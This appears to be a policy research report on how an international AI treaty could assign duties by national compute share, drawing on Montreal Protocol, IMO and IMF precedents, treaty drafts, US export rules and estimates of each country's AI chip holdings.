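In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the older chemicals and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. They could not use the old test to divide up the work, because it had closed in 1999 and measured chemicals that most countries no longer used. They split both the developed and the Article 5 states into two groups and named the members of the exceptional group in each, rather than writing a new test. The groups' schedules appear in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), and the names in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*.

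| Group | Baseline years | First limit | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% cut from 2036 |
| Most Article 5 states, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut from 2045 |
| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut from 2047 |

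All six Gulf monarchies are in the latest group, which has no stated criterion for membership. (A separate exemption for air conditioning in hot countries does have one. Peak monthly temperatures must average above 35°C in at least two months a year. But the parties applied it once and printed the 34 qualifying countries in an appendix.)

Listing countries by name probably helped with consent. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan joined the amendment in 2025, both on the later schedule, and it had 171 parties by the end of that year, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*. The drawback is that Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world per person, starts four years after most of sub-Saharan Africa. The parties can tighten the percentages and dates for everyone without fresh ratification, but the amendment has no mechanism for moving Qatar or any other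 state to a different group.

### Do states file their data?

Every party to the Montreal Protocol must report its production and trade in the controlled chemicals within nine months of the end of each year, and nearly all eventually do. By late August 2026, the secretariat had complete returns for every year from 1986 to 2023 and was missing only Armenia's for 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

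Parties are less good at reporting on time, and their punctuality has declined. For 2017, 190 of 197 parties reported by the 30 September deadline, compared with 163 of 198 for 2023 and 170 for 2024. The parties have also encouraged one another to report by 30 June, but the number that did so fell from 133 for 2017 to 74 for 2024.

A yearly share calculated the day after the reporting deadline would lack figures from roughly one state in seven. The UN fills such gaps with estimates, and an AI treaty would need to allow this too.

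Parties can also revise their data after they appear to have exceeded a limit. The secretariat listed eight cases in which a party seemed to have exceeded its limit for 2024, and five were resolved when the parties corrected their data. Mozambique nearly halved its figure for HFCs, which brought it just under its limit. Eritrea changed its figure from 169,266 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 169,245, four tonnes below its limit. These may be honest corrections, as small administrations do make mistakes. But states have the most reason to look for errors when they are slightly over a limit, and the protocol relies mainly on self-reported data.

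### Maritime dues follow the flag

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, charges each member a flat amount, an amount based on its ability to pay, and an amount based on the tonnage of merchant ships registered under its flag. The tonnage charge makes up most of the bill. The secretariat calculates the contributions each year from shipping registers, and the IMO's Assembly, which meets every two years, approves the budget.

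Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which few people think of as maritime powers, have received the largest bills from the International Maritime Organization. In recent years they have together paid more than a third of its dues, but they pay less than a tenth of one percent under the UN General Assembly scale. They run open registries, which accept ships from owners anywhere in exchange for fees, and most of the owners are in countries such as Greece, China and Japan.

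This has worked without much trouble, though it may look unfair to Liberia. A state with an open registry earns money from every ship it registers and can pass the dues on to the owners. If a treaty counted chips by location, a state that hosts foreign data centres could likewise recover its payments through taxes or licence fees. Limits and inspections would be harder to pass on.

The attribution rule did cause an early dispute, over seats on the agency's safety committee. The founding convention reserved at least eight of the 14 seats for the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 Liberia had the third-largest registered fleet and Panama the eighth, but the Assembly elected neither. Several traditional maritime states argued that ships flying those flags did not really belong to Liberia and Panama. In 1960 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to five, that registered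 tonnage was the measure, and noted that the organisation already used it to divide its expenses. The Assembly then elected a new committee that included both states.

If an AI treaty mentions a state's "compute" without saying whether location, ownership or use decides, governments will argue for whichever reading suits them, and may argue for one reading when the subject is payment and another when it is influence. Registration is also easier to change than location, because an owner can move a ship to another flag with paperwork, without moving the ship.

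### The IMF formula that governments can ignore

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty. A member's quota largely determines how much money it must provide, how many votes it has and how much it can normally borrow. Since 2008 the fund has used this formula to calculate what the quotas might be:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

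Each item is the member's share of the world total. Openness is payments to and receipts from other countries, and variability is how much a member's receipts and capital flows swing from year to year. The exponent moves a little weight from large members to small ones, and the fund then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

IMF staff update the calculation regularly, and in recent years it has put China's share at about 14%. China's actual share is 6.4%, slightly less than Japan's. On the UN scale, China pays nearly three times as much as Japan.

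The gap persists because the calculation does not automatically change quotas. The governors must review quotas at least every five years, but they may leave them unchanged. Any change needs 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block it alone. A member must also consent to any change in its own quota.

The International Monetary Fund's last realignment of quota shares took more than five years to come into force. The governors agreed to it in December 2010, the US Congress approved it in December 2015, and it took effect the following month, raising China's share from 4.0% to 6.4%. The next review ended in 2020 without an increase in quotas. In December 2023 the governors agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which would leave the shares unchanged. They asked the fund's Executive Board to develop, by June 2025, ways to realign the shares, possibly with a new formula,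 but that date passed without a realignment.

Even the equal increase had not taken effect by late 2025. It requires consent from members with 85% of the quotas, so it can't take effect without US consent. The next review is due by December 2028.

### Why the UN's formula takes effect and the IMF's stalls

Both organisations have a formula, good data and a regular timetable, so the difference probably comes mainly from what happens when governments fail to agree. A UN scale expires after three years, and the Assembly needs a new one to send out bills. The committee's calculation is then the obvious one to adopt, and a government that dislikes its rate has to win support for a change to the method. IMF quotas do not expire, so the old shares continue if the governors can't agree. This suits the members that would lose from a new calculation.

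The voting rules reinforce this. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly for budgetary questions, so China could not have blocked its increase alone. In practice, members usually settle the scale of assessments by consensus. At the IMF, the United States has the most votes and can block any change in quotas by itself.

At the UN, a larger share means a larger bill and no extra votes, so every member would like a smaller share and those whose shares fall have no reason to object. At the IMF, a larger share brings more influence, so members resist losing it. Drafters of an AI treaty may want to offer large compute holders more votes in return for higher payments. That would encourage them to sign, but it would also give the early leaders in compute a reason to oppose every later recalculation.

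The Montreal test took effect because the parties had agreed on the number in advance, so a state's status could follow from its data without renegotiating the threshold. But they kept the test open for only ten years, and when they had to allocate the next set of cuts, they negotiated which countries to name. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which a measured quantity decided how soon a state had to restrict an activity, and it set the timing of the cuts, not their final depth. The formulas that governments have allowed to run for decades, at the UN and the IMO, divide costs among member states.

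## How do AI treaty drafts and compute rules handle change so far?

No published draft of an AI treaty appears to set a state's duties by its share of the world's compute. The drafts mostly put the same technical limits on every state and let a few leading states change those limits. The closest real attempt to sort countries by compute was a US export rule of January 2025, which put nearly every country into one of three tiers and lasted four months.

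### The most detailed draft

The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

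The training limits would be the same for every party. They are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. No party could allow a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP of further training of an existing model. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval in advance.

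Every party would also have to move its larger groups of chips to declared sites where inspectors can monitor them. The threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the ban with an unmonitored cluster of that size would be slow. Parties would have 120 days to move the chips and submit a register of them, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. A treaty body could use the registers to calculate each party's compute four times a year, but no duty in the draft depends on a country's share of total compute.

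The United States and China would initially make up the Executive Council, which would adopt the budget, appoint the head of the technical body and decide on inspections of suspected sites. Both would have to agree on each decision, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. Their inspectors would have to approve in writing every run above 10^22 FLOP, whichever country hosted it. Only Council members would pay the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves.

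The Council therefore has a fixed list of two members. Another state could join only if both members agreed, no matter how much compute it hosted. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that the agreement can change quickly, and argue that no agreement could work without both countries. The arrangement seems right for now, but it would look worse if a third country came to host a tenth of the world's compute, because that country would have large duties and no vote on them.

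The draft also limits challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, to 20 a year in any one party's territory. This maximum is the same regardless of size, for the United States as for Luxembourg. The Council has to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection in its own territory.

### Who could change the numbers

The head of the technical body could change the FLOP limits or the cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The technical body would propose less urgent technical changes, and either Council member could veto them.

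Amendments to the articles themselves would take effect once the United States and China agreed, and other parties could only recommend them. Every amendment would in effect be an adjustment, a change that binds the parties without each ratifying it. All parties could attend a review conference every three years.

In principle, this is much faster than amending the climate convention. But if the two Council members disagree, the old numbers stay in force, as the old quotas do at the International Monetary Fund.

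### How eight proposals compare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys this draft and seven other proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement. Four set thresholds, none of which is a national share. The other four focus on verification methods and leave the numbers open. The survey excludes papers that deal only with institutional design, and some of those may propose national shares.

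The three other proposals with numbers are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Under the last of these, a global body would coordinate production quotas, export controls and a chip registry, and national governments would put the global rules into practice.

| Proposal | Training runs: oversight above | Training runs: ban above | Chip clusters: oversight above | Chip clusters: ban above |
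|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

(Miotti and Aguirre state their cluster limits in operations per second. The table converts them at the H100's rating of just under 10^15.)

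The compute thresholds above which these proposals ban training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Two of the proposals would require only a license for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit in the strictest proposal. The proposals agree fairly well on the kind of rule but hardly at all on the threshold, and most of the bargaining would be over the threshold.

### Counting sites instead of countries

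These proposals all use a facility threshold, a rule that attaches duties to each data centre or training run above a given size, whatever country it is in. This is a third option besides the fixed list and the recalculated share. It needs no list of countries because a state's burden grows with each large site it hosts.

If countries A, B and C from the first example keep all their chips in sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, C has one site at signature and ten some years later. Its registers and inspections grow about tenfold without a vote. B goes from 19 sites to 30, so its burden rises by more than half, whereas its bill fell under the share formula. A rise makes more sense than a fall if the duty is meant to increase with the danger.

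The site count also doesn't need a world total. C's duties depend only on what C hosts, so another state's missing data can't change them.

The weakness is that the count depends on how a state arranges its chips. If the threshold were 10,000 H100-equivalents and C spread its million over 200 sites of 5,000 each, it would have no obligations under the rule. Scher and colleagues address this partly by setting a very low threshold and partly by how they define a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job.

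A facility threshold also acts as an attribution rule, because the state where the site stands has to register it and admit the inspectors. A Gulf state that hosted American companies' data centres would have those duties, while the United States would have them only for sites on its own territory. The draft assigns responsibility for research more broadly. Scher and colleagues give the case of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and they would hold each of the three states responsible for its part.

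Payments and votes are harder to settle. A state's bill could be based on its number of sites, but someone would still have to set the charge per site or divide a total, which would reintroduce shares. The draft leaves both payments and votes to its list of two countries.

### Why a technical threshold ages too

A threshold in FLOP or chips will become outdated even if every country's share stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability about threefold each year. At that pace, it would take just over four years before a run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which oversight begins, could produce what had needed the forbidden 10^24 at the start. The cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection:

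16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6 H100-equivalents

After three years the limit would be below a single chip. This is the main reason the draft also bans research into more efficient training, which is probably its most controversial part. A treaty could instead divide its thresholds by three every January, but training efficiency does not improve at a steady rate. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

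A falling threshold can also drop below the size of site that satellites can reliably detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that size is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. A threshold that started at 10,000 would fall to about 370 after three years.

The European Union has the opposite problem. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and puts extra duties on the developer. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so more of them exceed this threshold over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that other researchers have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. The Act allows updates but has no formula for making them automatically.

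Scher and colleagues want to be able to lower their threshold because they aim to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, and reaching that level takes less compute every year. The EU may need to raise its threshold because it mainly wants to single out the most advanced models of the day, which keep getting bigger. Treaty drafters can't decide how a threshold should change until they have chosen between these aims.

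### How long should the agreement last?

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Finke prefers a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out under what conditions the parties could safely raise the compute limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Parties could withdraw with only four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and they might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up. None of the eight earlier arrangements Finke looked at, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the ozone agreements, set out criteria for ending the whole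 treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

An expiry date has worked well for the UN scale of assessments, because hardly anyone gains if the scale lapses, but it would probably work less well for compute limits. If a limit lapses, the leading developers are free to go ahead, so the government that most wants it gone can wait for it to expire. Finke acknowledges a related danger, that developers would spend the final months preparing for the limit to end. Unlimited duration avoids these problems but leaves old numbers in force whenever the Council is deadlocked.

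Time may matter more than either design allows for. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a plan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, in which the United States and China declare their compute, admit inspectors and pause frontier development for five years. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop advancing, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but less than six months if it resumed two years into the pause.

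As that time shrinks, the parties need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, which is still before the first review conference in the draft by Scher and colleagues, held after three years. The exact months mean little because the inputs are assumptions, but the need for more monitoring over time seems hard to dispute. The draft does let its Council limit yearly chip production, which would make the time shrink more slowly.

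Gan's model also gives a reason to track national compute, though the drafts don't act on it. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement that was stable when one country held most of the chips may therefore become unstable as the other country's share grows, even if every site complies.

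### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. This unilateral export rule determined how many chips other countries could buy, not what duties they owed. It is still the closest precedent for dividing the world into compute tiers.

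Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes the framework's two main elements, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and three tiers of countries with different terms. The 18 allies in the top tier, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions. About 120 countries had caps, and adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips at all, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

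The middle tier included all six Gulf monarchies, India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 EU members. The tiers were lists of named countries that reflected how far Washington trusted each government to keep chips from China, and no measured quantity would move a country from one tier to another.

The basic cap was about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027, the same for Bahrain as for India. That was about a third of one percent of the world's compute as it stood in January 2026. There were several ways around it:

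- A government that signed a security arrangement with the United States could double its cap.
- A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance in each country, which rose every quarter to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.
- The largest cloud companies could apply for a status that let them build in many countries, provided that they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25% outside the top tier.

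The 7% limit is the closest any of these texts comes to a recalculated share, although it applied to a company's own total, not the world's. It would have risen automatically, so a company that doubled its computing power could have doubled the amount it placed in the United Arab Emirates. The 50,000 cap, by contrast, would have covered a smaller share of the world's computing power each year.

Chip makers and cloud companies protested that the rule would send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and the European Commission objected to terms that divided EU member states. BIS had given exporters 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. Two days before that deadline, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It would formalise the rescission later and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion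 as Biden Exits*. BIS complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. In the same week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of about a hundred times what 50,000 H100s draw.

This failure is limited evidence about treaties, because the caps never took effect, the government changed a week after BIS issued them, and a treaty would have the consent of the states it sorted. Still, the Emirates went from capped customer to favoured partner within days, without any change in how much compute they had. When a list is based on trust, a country can get off it by making a deal. Some of the resentment was also about rank, which a treaty with named tiers would also have to deal with.

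### What has replaced it

The Diffusion Rule had no full replacement for a year and a half. An interim rule that formally removes most of it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The three worldwide tiers and their caps are gone. Chips now need a licence for export to countries in certain older export control groups, one of which has long included the six Gulf monarchies. BIS also named five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries, subject to reporting.

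The new rule also has a facility threshold. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide the computing power of more than about 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The exact threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use for chips, and an H100 rates 15,824. Linked data centres count as one site.

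BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from getting around shipment limits by renting the same chips remotely. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents therefore counts as Chinese use under the American rule, whereas the treaty drafts, which attribute chips by location, would make Malaysia responsible for it. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to closely examine the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites.

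## How well can each country's compute be measured every year?

Public estimates put the United States at around three quarters of the world's AI compute, whichever method they use. Estimates for China range from just over 5% to 15% or more. These estimates are good enough to show which country has the most compute, but they are a poor basis for dividing a bill or setting a tier boundary near China's share. They all depend heavily on one institute, Epoch AI, which catalogues large clusters, works out who bought chips, and tracks chips through customs records.

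### Cataloguing clusters

Researchers build a catalogue of clusters by searching company announcements, news reports and satellite images for individual sites. They record each site's chips, power supply, location, owner and users, then convert the chip counts into H100-equivalents.

Companies often reveal only a site's power supply, so the number of chips has to be estimated. For a site that the cloud company Nebius planned in New Jersey, Epoch AI estimated 150,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or about 380,000 H100-equivalents, from a stated 300 megawatts. By the catalogue's own power formula, that many chips would need 360 megawatts, so the estimate may be a fifth too high. Even large American sites can be poorly documented. The entry for a Microsoft and OpenAI cluster of 100,000 H100s in Arizona includes a note that almost everything about it is inference or rumour.

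The catalogue also misses most of the world's chips. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's catalogue, estimates that the catalogue covers 10% to 20% of existing capacity. In July 2026, a newer Epoch AI catalogue had more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction, with capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed compute, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

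Coverage of China is the weakest part of the data. Epoch AI lists many Chinese systems without naming a site or an owner, and the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese total as a lower bound. Its monthly series has no Chinese figures for the first half of 2025, and the July figure is only 3% above December's. American capacity in the catalogue grew by half over the same seven months. China's share of the catalogue therefore fell from 23% to 18%, and there is no way to tell how much of the fall was real. Under a treaty that used these figures, China's bill would have gone down partly because outsiders could not see its new sites.

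### Following the sales

The ownership method starts with chip sales. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have each sold, using revenue, prices, company disclosures and analysts' reports. These five designers account for most of the world's capacity. Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers, using their accounts, their capital spending and what is known about their data centres.

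Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total.

This method covers far more chips than the catalogue does, but it can't show which country they are in. A chip that Microsoft owns in Malaysia counts as American. The figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

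The estimate came out in April 2026, a little over three months after the date it describes. That is quick for international statistics, but the stock is growing fast. The capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At that pace, chips from the latest three months make up about a fifth of all capacity ever delivered, and chips from the latest year about three fifths. A delay has little effect on the shares if every country grows at the same rate, but otherwise it understates the shares of the fastest-growing countries, which recalculation is meant to capture.

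### Reading customs records

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so researchers can start there when they trace where chips go. Epoch AI's imports explorer, the source of its 72% figure for the United States, uses customs records to follow shipments to their destinations and adds the chips that countries make for themselves.

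Customs codes were not designed to measure compute. They are too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary processors and computers, as World Trade Atlas notes, and a shipment's dollar value reflects price as well as quantity. Two honest customs offices may also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the United States recorded more than twice as much in imports from Taiwan under the code for processing units as Taiwan recorded in exports to the United States. Under the code for other computer units, Taiwan's figure was more than four times the American one. But the two countries' totals across the three codes that the Federal Reserve uses for AI hardware were within 3% of each other.

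Chips also pass through other countries before reaching the one where they are used. In the spring of 2025, Mexico sent the United States about a third as much AI-related hardware as Taiwan did. A plain count of imports would treat the parts Mexico built into servers and shipped to the United States as Mexico's own compute.

Some disagreements between countries' trade records may be signs of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

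Customs data take a bit longer to appear than the ownership estimates. Epoch AI published its ownership estimates for the first half of 2026 in late October, while the customs data in the Federal Reserve's February 2026 release stopped at July 2025.

### Why the figures for China disagree

| Method | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster catalogue, Epoch AI's count | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
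| Same catalogue, from the Federal Reserve's totals | July 2025 | 69% | 18% |
| Ownership | End of 2025 | over 70%, from five companies | just over 5% |
| Customs and domestic production | Since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The top two rows use the same catalogue, but their figures differ by several points. Part of the difference probably comes from which entries each figure includes, because the figures are dated two months apart and Epoch AI leaves some doubtful or duplicate entries out of its standard analysis.

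The catalogue's figure for China is probably too high because it is a share of the clusters Epoch AI found. If Epoch AI found a larger fraction of China's chips than of America's, China's share would be too high, even though the Chinese total is a lower bound. The figure's date also matters because China's share of ownership has been falling. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data.

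The same report gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% by computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. So the choice of unit alone can nearly double a country's share. Measuring in H100-equivalents doesn't fully solve this problem, because Huawei's chips, now the largest source of computing power in China, may run slower in practice than their rated speed.

Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

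Epoch AI estimated the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. One estimate starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for about nine tenths of these. Epoch AI reduced the number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are detected, most likely about 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

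The other estimate starts with the grey market inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The median result is 700,000 chips. The combined figure is the average of the two sets of simulations.

An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, is well within Epoch AI's range. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on the same work. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) provides more independent evidence, at least that the trade continues. It uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes through university purchases and transshipment.

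Adding Epoch AI's range to the ownership figure puts China's share between 7% and 13%, with a central value a little above 8%. The customs figure of 10% is within that range. It may already include some smuggled chips, because selling them is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them from customs.

The methods agree much more closely for the United States, though they count different things. The five companies' 70% includes chips they keep abroad and omits all other American owners, including xAI, which had roughly another 3% at the end of 2025. The customs figure includes only chips that went to the United States, whoever owns them. These differences happen to offset each other. An error of a few points hardly matters for a country with 72%, but it could double or halve the share of almost any other country.

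### Whose compute is it?

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, so better data won't resolve it. Suppose a data centre in Norway has 100,000 H100-equivalents, a Japanese cloud company owns it, and a French AI developer rents all of it. If the world stock is 20 million, the site adds half a percentage point to the share of Norway, Japan or France, depending on whether compute is counted by location, owner or user.

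| Attribution rule | The chips count for | What a treaty body would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Location: where the chips stand | Norway | The site itself |
| Owner: where the owning company has its headquarters | Japan | Purchase and company records |
| User: where the company running work on them has its headquarters | France | Rental contracts and usage records |

Catalogues and customs records track where compute is located, while sales estimates track who owns it. Epoch AI has a separate data explorer for compute users. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes this explorer as covering the world's leading AI developers, so it has little data on countries whose companies are smaller.

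Location is the easiest rule to verify, because the chips stay in place while inspectors count them. It also assigns compute to the country that can admit inspectors or cut off the electricity. Ownership reflects who has the financial stake, which may suit payments, but a treaty would have to say which country is credited with the chips of subsidiaries and joint ventures. Use comes closest to showing who gains the capability, but it is the hardest to check, because the French company could give up its lease next month and a dozen firms from different countries could take its place.

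Assigning AI supply-chain activities to countries by company headquarters can give very different results from assigning them by location. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the two. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities but has companies in only one. Liu and Turobov caution that having a headquarters or a factory in a country doesn't prove that its government controls the activity.

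A treaty could use location for inspections and ownership for payments, but it has to apply one rule to all states for any given duty. If Norway reported by location and Japan by ownership, 100,000 Japanese-owned H100-equivalents in Norway would be counted twice. If the two countries swapped rules, those chips would not be counted at all. The shipping agency had a similar dispute over registered tonnage, which a court had to settle.

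### Planned sites do not count

TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, and China seventh, with 400,000. The Emirati figure is larger than the world total of about 20 million that Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply for the end of 2025.

TRG took its data from Epoch AI's cluster catalogue. Four entries account for nearly all of the UAE's total, and Epoch AI marks all four as planned.

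| Entry | H100-equivalents | Power | Planned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, phase 2 | 20,000,000 | 5,000 MW | 2030 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2,500,000 | 1,000 MW | 2029 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 250,000 | 200 MW | 2026 |
| G42 and Microsoft, Ajman | 55,000 | 100 MW | Third quarter of 2025 |

They add up to 22.8 million H100-equivalents and 6.3 gigawatts, against TRG's 23.1 million and 6.4 gigawatts. The sum probably also counts some capacity more than once, because Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI, is part of the 5-gigawatt campus, and its first 200 megawatts are part of its planned gigawatt. Epoch AI describes the number for the largest entry as a very rough estimate from the stated power and the completion year. TRG's total is also doubtful because its text lists only about 188,000 AI chips for the UAE. Each would have to equal about 120 H100s, and no chip on the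 market is that powerful.

The countries just below the UAE in the ranking have the same problem. Four planned sites make up almost all of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million, and one planned cluster is large enough to account for South Korea's 5.1 million. China does badly in this kind of ranking because little is known about what it plans to build.

The Federal Reserve's separate charts of existing and planned capacity show how much counting plans would change countries' shares. Excluding China, for which the Federal Reserve had too little information on plans, countries outside the United States and the European Union held about 12% of the catalogue's existing capacity in July 2025. Their share rises to 43% when every plan up to 2030 is included. If a treaty counted planned capacity, governments would have obligations based on facilities that may never open, and a state could move up a tier just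 by announcing a project.

The counting rule should therefore cover only installed chips, and the treaty has to define "installed" as more than delivered, for example as in a data centre and connected to power. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so this stock is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A rule based on delivery would count these chips before they were installed, and perhaps in a different place from where they end up. Idle chips can be put to work fairly quickly, though, so states should probably declare them separately and leave them out of the share.

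### What a treaty could add

Outside researchers have to infer figures that governments could require companies to report. A treaty could oblige each state to collect the number, model, location and owner of all AI chips above some minimum and report the totals. This would help most with China, where outsiders have the least information, and would also cover countries too small for anyone to have studied. But late and incomplete reports are common even under the Montreal Protocol, and a state whose duties depend on the figures it declares has a reason to distort them.

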